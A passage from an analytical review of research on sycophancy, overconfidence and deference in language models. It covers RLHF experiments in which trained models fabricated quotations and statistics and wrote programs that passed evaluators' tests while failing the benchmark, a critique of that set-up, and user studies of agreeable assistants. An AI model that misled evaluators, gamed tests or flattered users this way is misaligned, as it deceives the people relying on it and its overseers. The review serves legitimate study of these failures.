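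Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge 250 questions per task, without telling them whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. For reading comprehension, they hired 35 native English speakers with relevant experience, who had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Evaluators received a bonus for correct judgements. The table shows how their judgements changed.

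| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Under the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort does not explain the increase either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

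If accuracy stayed the same in the task-specific case, the 6.0-point rise in approval and 15.6-point rise in errors mean that evaluators accepted more wrong answers, amounting to 10.8% of all answers, and also rejected more right ones, amounting to 4.8%. Persuasion alone doesn't explain the extra rejections, so the arguments may have become harder to judge in general. By the same calculation, almost all the extra errors in the other two cases came from accepting wrong answers.

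### How the wrong answers convinced people

Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after training and read the evaluators' explanations. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. On a question about moving funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to accept it. Wen and colleagues write that this made the model appear authoritative. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it was less likely to argue for both options at once.

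The answers seemed authoritative because of the content of their arguments rather than because of strengtheners. In several of the examples that Wen and colleagues print, the answers from before and after training both open with "I think", followed by the chosen option, so a count of hedges could miss how a model becomes more convincing. The paper does not count epistemic markers. It reports that more evaluators were fully confident in accepting wrong answers after training, but this is the evaluators' confidence, not the model's.

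After training, the model's incorrect programs were more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written after training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and they contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Because code has no tone of voice, this half of the experiment provides evidence about looking correct but not about sounding authoritative.

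Wang and colleagues' survey offers a general explanation for such tactics. A reward reduces many qualities to one score, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can score the same. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for correctness. Accuracy rose, and on a subset of 160 questions the evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the approval-like rewards. In the reading task, the reward covered only the model's choice of option, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". This suggests that the approval-like rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, produced the persuasive arguments.

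### Missing passages in the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and argue that its set-up was unrealistic. The reward models scored arguments about a passage without receiving the passage, so they could not directly check whether an argument was true. This is consistent with a table in Wen and colleagues' appendix, which lists the reward model's input as the question, the options, the answer and the argument.

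During training, the language model received only the start of each passage, because the code limited its input to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as not containing enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

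They then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When the model had enough information to answer correctly, it apparently gained more from being right than from inventing evidence.

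The missing text may not have caused the original problem by itself. Chandna and colleagues ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the passages cut as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, yet they no longer found reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy. This doesn't fit their claim that the hacking was entirely due to missing information, since the information was still missing. Their definition also excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at 50%, even though its arguments might have become more persuasive.

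Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether their retrained model misleads people. They also did not retrain the programming model. They found that the code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These flaws are milder than the one in the reading task, which made most questions unanswerable.

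Chandna and colleagues report that the original paper's first author defended the missing passages by saying that human judges in earlier work had not had the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument. This is a fair objection to the original paper's description of the set-up as standard RLHF, but it does not invalidate the result for the human evaluators, who had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers.

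The flaw is partly useful for studying tone. A reward model that cannot check the facts can respond only to how plausible an argument seems, so the experiment shows what a model learns when it is rewarded almost entirely for plausibility. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. People who click thumbs-up on an answer they cannot check are in a similar position to that reward model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in deployed products, but distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid annotators.

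### Which conditions the two cases meet

The next table applies the three conditions to what each case measured and then to authority tone itself.

| Condition | Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update | Convincing arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task | Authority tone in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with training on the reward | Yes, but other changes came with it | Yes | Not measured |
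| Raises the reward when added alone | OpenAI suggests it, without a test | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rises without a matching gain in accuracy | OpenAI gives no accuracy figures | Yes, with shortened passages | Not measured |

Neither case meets any of the conditions for authority tone. The reading experiment comes closer, because evaluators found invented statistics authoritative and accuracy did not improve. If a count showed that such statistics became more common during training, the first and third conditions would hold for this way of sounding authoritative, at least in the original set-up. That might not be true with the full passage, because accuracy then rose by 23 points.

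The second condition would be the easiest to test, because it requires no new training or human evaluators. An experimenter could take arguments from the reading task, replace "I think Answer B is right" with "Answer B is certainly right", and score both versions with the same reward model. A second comparison could add or remove the invented statistics. Together, the comparisons would show whether the reward was higher for assured wording, the appearance of evidence, or both. OpenAI could do the same with whatever model it used to turn clicks into a reward.

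The case that comes closest to meeting all three conditions concerns stated confidence rather than tone. Leng and colleagues found a bias towards high confidence ratings in reward models, which meets the second condition. The other two can be checked against their results for Llama3-8B on everyday reasoning questions, from the run in which the biased reward model scored the ratings. If the model was overconfident at every rating it gave, its average confidence rose 7.1 points, from 92.6% to 99.7%, while its accuracy rose 5.7 points. The first and third conditions then hold too, although the third holds only narrowly.

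## What users prefer when an assistant agrees, disagrees or hedges

People who click thumbs-up are in the middle of their own conversations, and they may want different things than annotators paid to compare two replies do. In several recent experiments, people who talked to more and less agreeable assistants, or read their replies, usually rated the agreeable ones higher. It is harder to tell whether they also rated assistants lower for hedging, because none of these experiments varied hedging separately from agreement.

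### Four versions of one assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern, and the "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree even when the user was wrong. The baseline version had no added instructions.

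They first measured how sycophantic each version was. In the NLP Survey benchmark, a user states a view and the model picks one of two answers, so a model unaffected by that view would agree about half the time. The objective version agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%. The table shows results from two other benchmarks.

| Version | Validated the user | Avoided direct disagreement | Cleared both parties to a dispute | Correct after repeated challenges |
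|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 54.4% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 81.1% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 90.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 90.5% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The first three columns come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal questions and disputes. The third shows how often each version told both parties in a dispute that they were not at fault, when given the same dispute once from each side. The last column comes from TruthfulQA, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. On exam questions with no user opinion, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the prompts changed how the model responded to the user but not its general knowledge.

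The baseline was sometimes as sycophantic as the versions designed to be sycophantic. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 90% for the hard-sycophantic version and 65% for the objective one.

### How people rated the four versions

Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one version throughout and rated it on five-point scales after each discussion.

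The objective version did worst, with an average rating of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After adjusting for the topic and participants' initial views, Naveed and Fain found that the objective version scored lower than the baseline by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. It also scored significantly lower than both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction.

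The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the baseline. One reason may be that the baseline already agreed with people often enough to satisfy them. Another may be that its average ratings for satisfaction and trust were above 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

The version had no detectable effect on how often people changed their minds, which happened in about 37% of discussions, but the direction of the changes differed. Compared with the baseline, the objective version left people 0.36 points less favourable to the proposals, although this doesn't mean it moved them away from their original view or towards a better one. People also lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. That difference is less certain, because the overall test narrowly missed significance after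 correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

In a second study, 198 other people each wrote two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, then revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions.

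Naveed and Fain call the difference between reliability and ratings an "accuracy–approval gap", but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Whether governments should ban single-use plastics has no single correct answer, so participants had little chance to see that the objective version was better at sticking to correct answers. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, the ratings do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

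### The confound in the prompts

The system prompts, which Naveed and Fain print in full, differed in more than how readily the assistant should agree.

| | Objective | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user is wrong | Correct the user directly | Affirm first, then raise concerns tentatively | Never contradict the user |
| When the assistant is unsure | Admit it, with phrases like "I am not certain, but..." | Sound confident and minimise doubt | Avoid "I don't know" if it would make the user less confident |
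| Manner | Direct, brief and sparing with praise | Warm and supportive | Warm and supportive |

The objective version therefore had instructions to disagree and to admit uncertainty, while the soft-sycophantic version was instructed to agree and to sound sure. Participants might have disliked the objective version because it challenged them, hedged, or was curt.

The ratings alone cannot separate these causes. Suppose that disagreement, hedging and manner each shift the respect rating by a fixed amount. The objective version scored 0.71 points below the soft-sycophantic one, so:

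effect of disagreement + effect of hedging + effect of manner = −0.71

Many combinations satisfy this equation. Disagreement might account for the whole 0.7-point gap, or disagreement and hedging might each have lowered the score by about 0.35 points. Hedging might even have helped, if disagreement lowered the score by 0.9 points and an occasional "I am not certain" raised it by 0.2.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their prompts did not vary agreement independently of warmth and tone. They do not discuss the instructions about uncertainty, and because they do not report how often each version hedged, it is unclear how far the model followed those instructions. Under the soft-sycophantic prompt, the model was supposed to sound confident in general but tentative when it disagreed. That is the pattern to expect if pleasing the user makes some wording less confident.

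The same confound could affect training. If hedging usually accompanied disagreement, a reward model trained on ratings like these could learn to penalise both, even if users disliked only disagreement. It is unknown whether hedging and disagreement occur together that often in real feedback data.

Two more versions of the assistant would help show whether disagreement or hedging caused the objective version's low ratings. The first would challenge the user as readily as the objective version but state its points plainly. The second would agree as readily as the soft-sycophantic version but admit when it was unsure. All the versions would need to use similar amounts of praise and write replies of similar length. If disagreement caused the low ratings, users should rate the first new version about as low as the objective version. If hedging did, they should give the second low ratings instead.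 The experimenter would also have to count hedges in the conversations to check that the prompts worked. A complete test would vary whether the user was right.

The existing conversations could provide a weaker test. If people rated the objective version lower when it hedged more, hedging would become a more plausible cause, although the model might also hedge more where it disagreed.

### Warm and neutral replies to people in the wrong

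*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports an experiment on interpersonal disputes that comes closer to separating agreement from wording. The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On general advice questions, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the replies that clearly took a side, compared with 39% for humans. This comparison excludes most replies because they took no clear side.

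The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one that varied tone, 804 participants each imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read one reply. The reply either defended what they had done or said they were wrong, in either a neutral, machine-like style or a warm, human-like one. GPT-4o first wrote a reply defending each poster. The researchers then had it rewrite that reply to follow the community's criticism, and rewrite both replies in the tone of a close friend.

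Lee told reporters that keeping the content and making the delivery more neutral "made no difference", according to an Associated Press report on ScienceAlert. That is accurate for how people judged their own behaviour, but less so for how they judged the assistant. The next table draws on regression results from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The neutral column shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the reply defended them. The warm column adds the estimated change in that effect under the warm style.

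| Rating | Effect of agreement, neutral style | Effect of agreement, warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Own behaviour was right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

The trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. Agreement made people about two points surer that they had been right, whatever the style. By contrast, all four advantages in how people rated the assistant were smaller in the warm style, and the advantage in trust in its integrity disappeared. Only this last difference between styles remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the other three are suggestive at best. (The *Science* article gives −0.57 for the change in trust in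 integrity. In the preprint, that number belongs to the likelihood of using the assistant again, and the change in trust in integrity is −0.63.)

The neutral replies here are plain statements without hedges, which readers tend to take as confident. The preprint includes the four replies to a man who announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The neutral replies open with "You are in the wrong" and "You're not in the wrong". The warm defence strengthens its verdict with "definitely". The warm criticism hedges, with "I do think you were in the wrong" and a comment that the timing "might have felt a bit insensitive".

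In this example, the warm style made agreement sound surer and disagreement less sure. If the other replies followed the same pattern, the experiment varied hedging only together with friendliness. Participants trusted the warm critic's integrity more than the neutral critic's, by 0.41 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.78). This result is consistent with a preference for softened disagreement, but the warm critic also wrote "I'm here for you" and ended with a heart, and no participant read a reply that was hedged but otherwise neutral.

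The neutral replies are also evidence that people like agreement for its own sake. Both versions state a verdict without hedging, yet people rated the agreeing one 0.64 points higher for quality. Some of that difference may be a reaction to harshness, because the critical one also calls the man's actions "poorly thought out" and suggests that they explain why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family.

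In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model was instructed to regard the user's actions as reasonable in one condition and unacceptable in the other. Both prompts specified a polite, respectful and empathic tone, and neither mentioned certainty. The agreeing model still scored 0.46 points higher for quality and 0.43 higher for trust in its competence. Because the prompts differed only in the verdict, this is better evidence about agreement than Naveed and Fain's comparison, although the disagreeing model may have hedged more without being instructed to.

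Trust fell by about 13% of the scale in Naveed and Fain's study, compared with 6% in the other study, even though their objective version wasn't instructed to condemn anyone. That version's hedging or curt manner may have contributed, as may the studies' different tasks and questionnaires.

Cheng's experiments compared approval with disapproval but included no neutral verdict. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether people reward agreement, punish criticism or do both.

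### Agreement and flattery

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement against a balanced view rather than against criticism. In the study, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that began with points for and against. After hearing the person's opinion, the chatbot either moved towards it or stayed balanced. It also either praised the person or stayed neutral and factual, giving four combinations.

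Moving towards the person's opinion made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust, but it made a chatbot that gave compliments seem less authentic and lowered trust. But compliments also raised trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social partner. Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but become suspicious when a chatbot both praises them and shifts towards their opinion.

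This result is consistent with Cheng's figures, in which agreement raised trust in the integrity of the neutral assistant but not the warm one. Together they suggest that agreement earns more trust when it looks like impartial judgement than when it looks like flattery. If approval ratings reflected trust, training on them would favour sycophancy in a matter-of-fact style, and sycophancy and overconfident phrasing could increase together. But neither experiment asked people how confident the assistant sounded, and a neutral style can be either assured or tentative. A thumbs-up may also reflect enjoyment more than trust.

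People may be less forgiving when the agreement concerns facts. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested 100 people, some of whom did a task with a model that gave false answers to match their beliefs. That group relied on the model only 58% of the time and reported less trust in it afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. People have no such errors to catch in disputes about a family Christmas or opinions on driverless cars.

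### How agreement affects users' own certainty

Sycophancy can also make users overconfident. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, according to a summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). People also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward. They judged the sycophantic replies to be better and were more willing to use the chatbots again. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, according to PsyPost's report, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

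The study's title refers to the user's overconfidence, which an assistant can cause without sounding certain. Batista and Griffiths explain how this can happen even when the user reasons correctly from the evidence. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, and the first example is 2-4-6. The true rule is "three even numbers", but the user is undecided between that and "even numbers that go up by two". A sycophantic chatbot picks further examples that fit the user's guess, such as 8-10-12.

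That example fits both rules, but the narrower rule allows far fewer examples, so each one that fits is more likely under it. If each is ten times as likely, a user who assumes that the chatbot draws its examples from the true rule should raise the probability of the narrower rule from 50% to 91% after one example, and to 99% after two. The user becomes almost certain of a false rule, even though every example was true and none contained a strengthener.

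Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a number rule with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the default model, fewer than the 11.8% who did with a version told to validate their thinking enthusiastically. The default model also inflated people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic prompting did. Confidence comparisons with the random group need some caution because 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw only confirming examples.

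Greater certainty among users therefore does not show that an assistant used overconfident wording. Likewise, the people who lost confidence after talking to Naveed and Fain's objective version could have been reacting to its counterarguments or to its hedges.

In a third experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 801 people read the neutral replies from the first experiment, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label did not significantly change how much agreement convinced people that they were right, but agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. An assured, impartial manner might therefore strengthen the influence of sycophancy. However, Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so the link could run the other way. People convinced that they were right may have seen an adviser who agreed with them as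 objective and one who criticised them as biased.

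## Why models that sound certain give way when challenged

An assistant may write "I'm certain the capital is Canberra" and then, when the user objects, apologise and agree that it is Sydney. One explanation for this reversal is that training for approval taught the model to please whoever is talking to it. The model may also have been uncertain from the start, despite its wording, or models may give too much weight to new claims, whoever makes them.

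A model can sound too sure and still give way too easily, because these are errors in different quantities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates them:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two possible answers, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if the model were right and 70% if it were wrong, so the disagreement multiplies the model's odds by 30/70. The new odds are 4 × 3/7 = 1.71 to 1, or a 63% chance that the model is right. The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. A model that is overconfident and also gives way too easily makes two separate errors, starting with odds that are too high and then treating the objection as stronger evidence than it is.

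### An adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their main subject, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second turn, the researchers showed Gemma another language model's answer and told it that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

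They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. Human subjects remember what they said, so this comparison is possible only with a machine. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities Gemma gave to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian ideal, in percentage points.

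| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When Gemma received no advice and its first answer was hidden, its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, so asking twice does not distort its confidence. The other conditions reveal two opposing biases.

### Sticking to a visible answer

Gemma was much more confident in its answer when it could see it, although the answer contained no new information. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. When it received opposing advice, it changed its answer 39.2% of the time if the answer was visible and 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

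Gemma did more than copy the answer it was shown. In a test on which of two numbers was even, it changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, but when the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. Its bias toward keeping an answer it could see also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed its answer about equally often whether the earlier answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

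A later experiment complicates the reading that models defend an answer because it is theirs. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. After a note from "another participant" naming a wrong option, 27.6% of its correct answers became wrong. When the prompt replayed the model's own correct reasoning before the note, only 1.9% did. The replay gave almost the same protection when it was presented as another participant's solution. Compared with no replay, it reduced the note's effect on the error rate by 22.2 points, versus 22.3 points when it was presented as the model's own.

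The two findings may be compatible, because Ni replayed a full explanation and Kumaran's team showed only an option. A model may stick with an answer that comes with reasoning, whoever wrote it, but stick with a bare answer only if it is the model's own. Ni also tried quoting a bare answer from someone else but drew no conclusion, because about a fifth of those outputs hit the length limit.

Showing Qwen its earlier reasoning helped it keep correct answers when the objection was bad, but also made it less likely to correct wrong answers when the objection was good. When Qwen couldn't see that reasoning, it corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers after a note that only named the right option. When it could, it corrected 23.3%, or 71.4% if the note also gave a true explanation.

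### Too much weight on opposing advice

The second bias Kumaran describes is clearest when the first answer is hidden. Opposing advice then moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as a Bayesian update would, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the earlier example, an objection from a 70% accurate adviser should lower confidence from 80% to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower it to 37%, and the model would switch answers.

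An ideal reasoner switches to an adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the reasoner's own confidence. Gemma switched at least half the time until its confidence reached 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60%, and 96% for one with 70%. The 77% figure is especially odd because, on a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its answer should have no effect.

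In an ordinary chat, though, the assistant's earlier answer stays visible. When Gemma's first answer was visible, it switched in 39.2% of cases after opposing advice, but its average confidence in that first answer was still 8.6 points too high. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than its overreaction to the advice lowered it. When Kumaran and colleagues subtracted that boost, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had. A model can therefore give way often and still, on average, revise its confidence too little.

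GPT-4o also showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers could not get the probabilities needed to test it for overweighting. The smallest model tested, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, did not follow advice at all. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Whether a wish to please explains the asymmetry

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy usually means giving too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, so giving too much weight only to opposing advice must be something else. They acknowledge that RLHF may have made models too deferential, and suggest repeating the test on models trained without it.

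Part of the asymmetry arises because a model that is already confident has little room to become more so. Suppose a model treats every 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate, whichever side the adviser takes. If it starts at 80% confidence, disagreement would lower its confidence to 31%, a drop of 49 points where 17 would be right. Agreement would raise it to 97%, a gain of 17 points where 10 would be right. The model overrates both kinds of advice equally, but its shift is 2.9 times the correct size for disagreement and 1.7 times for agreement. Gemma's ratio for agreement is only 1.10, so some real asymmetry probably remains.

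Even a real asymmetry between the effects of agreement and disagreement would not rule out sycophancy. An assistant can please a user who agrees with it without changing its answer, but it has to switch to please one who disagrees. Sycophancy could still appear after agreement as extra enthusiasm, such as "You're absolutely right", but Kumaran's team measured the probabilities of two options, which such enthusiasm need not affect.

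The experiment's set-up is stronger evidence than the asymmetry that Gemma was not changing its answers to please the user. The advice came from another machine, and the user gave no opinion. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, the prompt showed no disagreement, only a suggestion that conflicted with that answer, so "criticism" is a loose description of this condition. The prompt told Gemma that it could change its answer, which might hint that it should, but the same sentence appeared when the adviser agreed or gave no answer.

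Training for approval could still be the original cause. If raters rewarded models for accepting users' corrections, the models might have learned to accept corrections from anyone, even when there is no user to please.

### Measuring doubt before the challenge

An objection should have more effect when the model is already unsure. Many tests of sycophancy count every changed answer without checking whether the model was unsure beforehand. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step test called MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation) that measures the model's uncertainty first.

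In the first step, the model answers the same ten-option question 100 times. The spread of its answers gives the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

entropy = −(sum of share × log₂(share), over all answers given)

Suppose 50 of the 100 answers are Canberra, 25 are Sydney and 25 are Melbourne. Canberra contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, and Sydney and Melbourne each contribute 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all 100 answers are Canberra, the entropy is 0. An even spread over ten options gives the maximum, 3.32 bits.

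The second step measures whether the model switches its answer. Guo and colleagues reduce each question to the right answer and three random wrong ones, and the model picks one. They then offer a new option, which is always wrong, and ask for a final choice between it and the model's first answer. The questions covered medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. Six of the seven models were open, and the seventh, GPT-5.4, answered 300 questions per subject 50 times each.

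| Model and subject | Switched, all questions | Switched, zero entropy | Switched, entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 9.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 20.4% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, diagnosis | 52.3% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, diagnosis | 41.0% | 39.9% | 53.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

In almost every combination of model and subject, models switched more often when their answers had varied. The difference was largest for Llama, but the three percentages imply that its answers varied on only about 4% of the 844 economics questions, or roughly 35. About two-thirds of its switches came from questions on which all 100 answers had agreed, so doubt does not account for most of them.

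In a further test, Guo and colleagues suggested the wrong option that the model had picked most often in the first step. Models switched to these plausible options more readily, whether or not their entropy was zero. High entropy and a plausible suggestion therefore tend to go together, because a model that spreads its answers over several options is more likely to be offered one it has already picked.

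### What switching at zero entropy means

Guo and colleagues use "pure sycophancy" to describe a model switching its answer at zero entropy, meaning after it gave the same answer 100 times. They attribute this to alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. On this reading, the model had no doubt, so only social pressure can have made it switch. Each step of that argument is open to question.

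Sampling a model's answers a limited number of times can miss a small amount of doubt. A model that gives a different answer 1% of the time will still give 100 identical answers in 37% of cases, and 50 identical answers, as in the GPT-5.4 test, in 61%. This is probably a minor problem, because an alternative with a probability above 3% would nearly always appear at least once in 100 samples, and doubt that small seems unlikely to explain a switching rate of 40%.

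A bigger problem is that repeated answers measure consistency, which can be much higher than accuracy. Kumaran's team had to divide the log-odds of Gemma 3 12B's probabilities by 3.3 to match its accuracy on the latitude questions, which turns a 99% probability into 80%. A model this overconfident could give the same answer nearly every time and be wrong about once in five. The figures in the table imply that Gemma 3 27B had zero entropy on about 92% of the diagnosis questions, yet it abandoned 39.9% of those answers. It may have been sycophantic, or it may have answered consistently without knowing the answers.

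Training may have created some of that consistency. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the share of Canberra answers rose from 70% to 95% although the model had learned nothing new. This lowers the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.29, and stronger training could take it close to zero. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 is consistent with such an effect, since it shows that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning.

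If training makes a model's answers more consistent, MUSE controls for a variable that the training has changed. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and half-knows the other 40. When challenged, it switches its answer on 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, simply because doubt makes suggestions more persuasive. Training then makes its answers to 20 of the half-known questions fully consistent without changing how often it switches. The zero-entropy group grows from 60 to 80 questions, with 3 + 10 = 13 switches, so "pure sycophancy" rises from 5% to 16% even though the model defers no more often than before.

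A comparison with base models would help separate these effects. Guo's team tested only instruction-tuned models and acknowledges that their test doesn't isolate what instruction tuning contributed.

The wording of the test also raises doubt about whether the switching should be called sycophancy. In the main experiment, the prompt asked the model to consider an "alternative option" without saying that the user or anyone else believed it, so the model had no opinion to side with. Guo and colleagues compared this neutral wording with "I believe the correct answer is..." and with a claim that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested the option. Models generally switched more often as the claimed expertise rose. The difference in switching rates between the neutral wording and "I believe" is a better estimate of sycophancy than the rate under neutral wording alone.

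The two steps also use different sets of options. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time it sees the ten-option question. When the researchers cut the options to four, that answer remains in only a third of cases. In the rest, the model has to pick a different answer, and its zero entropy doesn't describe that one. In one case in nine, the "new" option is the model's original answer, and returning to it would count as pure sycophancy. This mismatch would matter most on questions that models often get wrong.

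MUSE shows that the spread of a model's answers helps predict whether it will give way, so a raw switching rate reflects both uncertainty and deference. But the switching rate it reports at zero entropy, where all of a model's answers agree, is neither a clean measure of sycophancy nor an upper limit on it, because an uncertain model may also switch to please someone.

### Deference to users and to other sources

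If models gave way mainly to please the user, a claim should sway them most when the user makes it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this by attributing the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The table shows how many percentage points each attribution added to the rate of wrong answers on trivia questions.

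| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

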